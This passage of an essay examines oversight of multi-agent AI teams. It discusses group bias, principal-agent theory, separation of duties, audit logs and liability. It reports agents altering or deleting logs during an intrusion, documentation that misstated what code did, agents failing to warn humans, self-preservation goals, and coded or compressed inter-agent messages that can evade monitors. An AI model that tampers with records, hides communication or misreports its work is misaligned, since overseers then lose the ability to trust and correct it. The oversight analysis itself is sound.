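The outcome also became more predictable as groups grew. With GPT-4o, single agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically every time. A developer who tested a group of ten would see a moderate bias and might not expect a complete one in a group of a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

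That predictability should help an overseer who can test a group at full size. Flint and colleagues could do this with little computation because an agent that remembers five rounds has only 1,365 possible memories. They recorded the model's probabilities for each memory, then simulated large groups without running the model again. Agents that read long documents have far too many possible memories for this method. Choosing a word is also very different from making a decision with consequences, and every group consisted of copies of one model.

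### Delegation and private information

Economists use principal-agent theory to study similar problems in human organizations. A principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may want something different. The principal also can't see everything the agent does. The usual remedies are to monitor the agent or tie the agent's pay to results.

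*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to teams in which a supervising AI agent delegates work to specialists and combines their answers. Designers of earlier systems could assume that all the agents shared one objective. The paper argues that this assumption is no longer safe because language models have shown signs of having their own goals, such as self-preservation.

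In a team where one AI agent supervises specialist agents, the supervisor is an agent to the user and a principal to the specialists. If a specialist breaks a rule and doesn't mention it, the supervisor can give the user an honest report that is still wrong. A user who wants to know what happened has to check the specialists' work as well.

The theory explains hidden information well, but conflicts of interest explain less of what Shen and colleagues saw. Their agents all had the same goal, and many did harm while trying to help other agents. Rewarding such an agent for doing its own part well could make the problem worse. The agent would need to know more about the whole task and have a reason to speak up about it.

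### Which oversight tools carry over from human organizations?

Companies keep records partly because nobody can watch every employee. Developers can keep fuller records of AI teams, since they can easily log every message and action. But what agents write about their work may not match what they do. In one of Shen and colleagues' software runs, an agent wrote in the team's documentation that its news recommender would minimize misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the 50 articles the system recommended, compared with 20% for a single agent's system. An auditor who read only the documentation would have missed the problem. The agents may have misunderstood each other, since the same ranking would have made sense in a tool for choosing articles to fact-check.

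Official records can also become false when no agent is trying to deceive. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which five agents dealt with an outage at an important customer. Each agent summarized the cause in terms of its own job, and the next built on that summary. By the sixth round, the real cause had disappeared from the record. The billing system had also stopped a clock that should have triggered a credit for the customer. All five agents had received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent in the same scenario kept the record accurate.

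Several scenarios were tried before one was found in which the simulated team went wrong, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not that it usually does. In some of the earlier attempts, all the agents could see the same document, and the problem didn't appear. A shared record may therefore be an easy safeguard to add.

Records are also less useful if agents can change them. In the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Developers therefore need to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

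*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a larger team of agents produces more actions and messages, and that these become harder to interpret because the important events are spread across many agents. If 50 agents each sent 100 messages a day, an auditor reading one message a minute would need about 83 hours to read one day's messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that even with a single agent, intermediate steps appear faster than users can review them.

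Auditors of human companies have the same problem and deal with it by checking samples. Auditors of AI teams can also rerun the work, whereas a company can't repeat a past year of business. Shen and colleagues, for example, ran their software tasks 50 times. Auditors could restore a team to an earlier state, change one instruction and see whether the result changed, or question each agent separately without the others finding out. Reruns would be less informative if the agents recognised the test and behaved better, or if the original work depended on outside events that the auditor couldn't recreate.

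An audit after the event also can't undo the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions. The alternative is for a person to check the work as it happens, as the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when agents delegate to one another, a person may never see the intermediate results. It calls for designs that guarantee points at which a person can meaningfully intervene. Payments and data deletions would be natural points for the work to stop until somebody approves it.

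**Separation of duties.** In a well-run bank, the employee who requests a large payment can't also approve it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for AI teams. A team has "k-oversight" if at least $k$ agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and three-oversight against two working together.

Copies of one model share blind spots, so a second reviewer may miss what the first missed. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers often just ran the existing tests and approved the work. They suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents check their own work less, because each assumes ethics is someone else's job. Separating duties should therefore work better with different models, different information and explicit instructions to look for harm.

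Limits on permissions carry over more easily, because software can enforce them exactly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that when an agent creates another, the new agent should generally get only some of its creator's permissions. For example, an agent that drafts invoices doesn't need permission to pay them.

**Personal liability.** Prison can't deter an AI agent, so the law has to find a person to hold responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares a team of agents to a criminal gang with several levels of management. If a user's agent creates other agents, which create more, the user's instructions end up far removed from what the last agents do, which makes intent hard to prove.

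Responsibility is also hard to assign when several people share oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) covers only one person supervising one or more agents, because its analysis of responsibility doesn't readily extend to several overseers, agents that negotiate jointly or an institution in charge. Company law offers a partial solution. Since 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required the heads of US public companies to personally certify their financial reports. A similar rule could make a named person answer for an AI team, regardless of what its agents said to one another. That would be fair only if the person could inspect and stop the team's work.

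Employees often discover wrongdoing before auditors do, but may not report it for fear of losing their jobs. AI agents have no careers to protect, and a developer can give every agent a way to report problems directly to a person. That would have helped in the consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied, where agents objected but could only email colleagues, who ignored them.

Agents won't necessarily use such a channel. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a person about the Hugging Face intrusion. The explainer quotes three agents that considered doing so.

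A developer could train agents to report problems more readily, but they would then raise more false alarms. If 1,000 agents each did ten tasks a day and wrongly reported 1% of them, somebody would have to investigate 100 false reports every day. A second AI could sort the reports first, but it might dismiss one about a real problem.

### The case that groups are easier to inspect

Shen and colleagues compared a team with one copy of the same model, but one copy may not be able to do the team's job. A developer may then have to choose between a team and a more capable single system. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) compares a group of AIs with a single AI that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group.

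Ngo suggests that a group of AI agents might be easier to understand than a single AI because its members have to communicate in a standard language, while the parts of a single AI may have developed specialised ways of communicating that nobody else can read. Limiting how much the members can send might help further. People, for example, think far more than they can put into words, so what they choose to say helps show what they consider important.

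Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, replied that such a limit could have the opposite effect by giving agents a reason to compress their messages. Perfectly compressed text looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. A developer could require plain language and check that an unrelated model understood the messages well enough to do the work. But plain messages can still carry hidden meanings, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites research on agents that secretly collaborate in coded language.

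Ngo's argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2020, because many single agents now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and an overseer can read that too. Written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, but leaving something important out of a message between agents may cause a visible failure, because the recipient has to work from the message. This check on omissions would disappear if copies of a model shared internal states directly instead of writing to each other.

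Ngo thought groups of agents might be harder to retrain than single agents, but he didn't claim that they would be safer overall. A developer who sees only the group's result can't easily tell which member was responsible for it. If one agent tries out a new skill and disrupts the others, the group's score falls, and training may teach that agent to stop experimenting. In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar problem in teams of people, where individual effort is hard to reward if only the joint output is visible.

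Ngo was also unsure whether a group would pursue goals more or less forcefully than a single AI. Members with different goals might hold each other back, but competition between them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. He concluded that it was unclear which to prefer.

The experiments with AI teams can't settle this, because none compares a team with a single system of equal ability. Researchers could choose a team of smaller models and one larger model that do the same jobs equally well, then give auditors the same number of hours to look for violations in each. Suppose the team broke a rule in 20 jobs out of 100 and the auditors caught 80% of the violations, while the single model broke a rule in 10 jobs out of 100 and the auditors caught half. The auditors would miss four of the team's violations and five of the single model's, so they would let less harm through from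 the team even though it behaved worse.
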